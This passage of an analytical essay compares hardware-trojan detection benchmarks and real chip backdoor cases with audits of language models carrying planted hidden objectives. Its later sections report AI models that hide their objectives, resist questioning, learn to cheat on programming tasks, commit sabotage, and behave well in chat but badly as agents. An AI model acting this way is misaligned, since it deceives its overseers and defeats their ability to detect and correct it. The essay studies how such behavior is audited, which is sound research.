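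Trust-Hub's circuits have at most tens of thousands of gates, while a modern chip can have tens of millions or more. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) created seven larger test designs, the biggest with 1.78 million nodes and 9.68 million connections. They write that trojans typically make up far less than 0.1% of a real design, compared with 0.6% in Whitten and colleagues' data.

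This difference alone can make a detector much less useful. Whitten and colleagues' classifier found 69% of trojan gates and wrongly flagged 0.48% of harmless ones. Suppose it did equally well on a design with a million gates, 100 of which belong to a trojan. It would find 69 of them and flag about 4,800 harmless gates, so its precision would fall from 48% to 1.4%. SALTY would find 98 but flag about 18,600 harmless gates. An engineer might still prefer checking several thousand gates to checking a million, particularly if the trojan's gates were close together.

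Popryho and colleagues trained three detectors on Trust-Hub and tested them on seven of their own designs. HW2VEC could not process the four largest. On the smallest, it flagged rarely active parts of the circuit but did not identify the trigger, and on the next smallest it did no better than chance on the rarest 1% of signals. The other two detectors, both from the same research group as the paper, could process all seven. They highlighted parts of the affected regions but did not locate the exact trigger. The better one had an accuracy of 49% to 70%, which is hard to interpret without a false positive rate.

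These test cases are realistic in size but not in their payloads, which the researchers made harmless for safety. The designs would therefore fail Krieg's maliciousness criterion. This matters little for a program that examines structure, but a detector that looks for harmful effects would have nothing to find.

### A contest over chip layouts

A fixed collection of trojans also cannot adapt to a new defense. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that Knechtel and colleagues held in 2023, in which people both attacked and defended chip layouts. The contest used freely available design rules for a 7-nanometer manufacturing process, and it tested whether defenses could prevent trojans from being inserted, not whether trojans could be detected.

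Four blue teams with 23 designers spent an estimated 3,240 hours trying to rearrange the layouts of six cryptographic circuits so that a foundry would have no room to add a trojan. Their layouts had to remain functional, fast enough and manufacturable, and about half of their 497 submissions broke at least one rule. A red team of three experts spent about 1,080 hours trying to add 36 different trojans.

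The blue teams made the attacks considerably harder, but no team eliminated all the free space in any layout. The red team could fit every trojan into every protected layout, although nearly every insertion caused a timing or manufacturing violation that could have exposed the change or ruined the chip. Out of 108 possible combinations of 36 trojans and the layouts of the three best blue teams, the red team managed only one insertion without a violation during the contest.

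The organizers had not allowed the red team to change its methods during the contest, which favored the defenders. Afterward the red team improved its methods, and the number of insertions without violations rose from one to 18. Nine of these were in the winning team's layouts, which previously had none. Knechtel and colleagues conclude that even the best defenses can fail against an attacker who adapts. But the blue teams had no chance to respond, so the final figures somewhat favor the attackers.

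### Trojans outside the laboratory

Krieg wrote in 2023 that no real trojan attack had been reported. Several discoveries resemble one, but none is a confirmed case of a foundry adding circuitry to someone else's chip.

In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods announced that they had found a backdoor in a military-grade FPGA. They had used a sensitive side-channel technique to extract a secret key that gave access to protected parts of the chip. The vendor, Microsemi, replied that the chip had no feature designed to bypass the user's security. It said the chip had an internal test facility, but that this was disabled on all shipped devices and that nobody could enter it on a customer's programmed chip without the customer's passcode.

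In August 2024, Philippe Teuwen of the security company Quarkslab described a backdoor in the FM11RF08S, a contactless card chip made by Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics. The chip is compatible with MIFARE Classic, a type of card that many hotels and offices use for door access. All the cards Teuwen examined accepted the same secret key, and anyone who knew it could recover the user's own keys after a few minutes near the card.

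Other hidden features have more innocent explanations. In December 2023 the security company Kaspersky reported that attackers had used an undocumented hardware feature in Apple's chips to spy on iPhones. Kaspersky suspected that engineers had intended it for debugging or testing, or had left it in by mistake. In March 2025 another security company, Tarlogic, announced that it had found 29 undocumented commands in the ESP32, a cheap and very common wireless chip, and called them a "backdoor". The manufacturer, Espressif, said the commands were for debugging and that nobody could trigger them by radio, and Tarlogic began calling them a "hidden feature" instead.

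Unlike most of Trust-Hub's trojans, these features seem to have been part of the manufacturer's own product, so comparing a chip with its layout would probably not have exposed them. An inspector also can't tell from the circuitry alone why it is there, since the same circuit can serve as a test facility or a backdoor. The people who found these features were studying particular products or investigating an attack, not running the detectors that researchers score on Trust-Hub.

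The lack of confirmed foundry trojans is weak evidence that they are rare. If each one had a 1% chance of being discovered and made public, 300 could exist and there would still be about a 5% chance that none had been reported. If the chance of discovery were 50%, more than four would be unlikely to all go unreported. The true chance is probably low, because few people take finished chips apart to look for trojans, and a company or government that found one might keep quiet.

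Attackers may also have easier options. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that the US National Security Agency had intercepted network equipment during shipping and installed altered firmware, which requires no change to a chip. Krieg considers an attack that combines hardware and software more plausible than one in hardware alone. The list of known cases would be short whether trojans are rare or well hidden, so we can't tell from the list alone which explanation is right.

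### Auditing networks with planted objectives

Researchers who study hidden behavior in neural networks also have few real cases to study. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to give answers that reward models score highly, even when users would not like them. Reward models, which are programs that grade a model's answers during training, can give high scores for odd reasons. One of the biases the researchers invented was a higher score for recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective.

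Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to the weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts to the model and did not find it.

This was a much better test than one in which the investigators already know the answer, and the results suggest that access matters a lot. However, the teams examined only one model, and it did have a hidden objective. Like the FANCI contest, the exercise could not measure how often the teams would have reported a hidden objective in a model without one. The objective also affected answers to ordinary requests, so the teams did not need to find a rare trigger, as they would have with a sleeper agent.

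Later audits have used more models and replaced the human teams with AI agents. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behavior, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, which the models do not disclose when asked. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help an AI agent investigate. The agent did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts for the suspect model, and less well with tools that examined the suspect model's internals.

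*AuditBench* also found that success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behavior. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples of the behavior. Further training to resist questioning made models even harder to audit. The behavior could be the same in each case, so an auditing tool's score partly reflects the training method. A behavior that nobody planted would come from yet another kind of training, and it could be easier or harder to find than any in the benchmark.

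### Planted conditionals and natural ones

Krieg's criteria are also useful for judging planted conditionals. The sleeper agents clearly met the persistence criterion, since their hidden behavior survived safety training. It is less clear that they were stealthy, because the trigger left a strong signal in the activations. That signal may come from the way the researchers trained the models, like the traces that Minder and colleagues found. A detector that relies on such traces may do well on planted test cases but miss a conditional that developed during a long and varied training run, much as HW2VEC did well until someone rearranged the gates.

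Results on planted conditionals could also understate how easily testing finds natural ones, since natural conditionals may have less precise triggers.

The best test would use conditionals that nobody planted, and a few experiments come close. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on real programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. It learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, including sabotage. After standard safety training with chat-style prompts, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, a split the researchers had not designed.

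The experiment was still partly artificial, because the researchers had told the model about ways to cheat and chosen tasks where those methods worked. The condition was also broad, so ordinary testing could find it if the tests included agent tasks. The experiment shows that training can produce a conditional that nobody intended, but not whether training also produces conditionals with very rare triggers. If it does, those conditionals would be the hardest to collect as test cases, because someone would have to detect them first.
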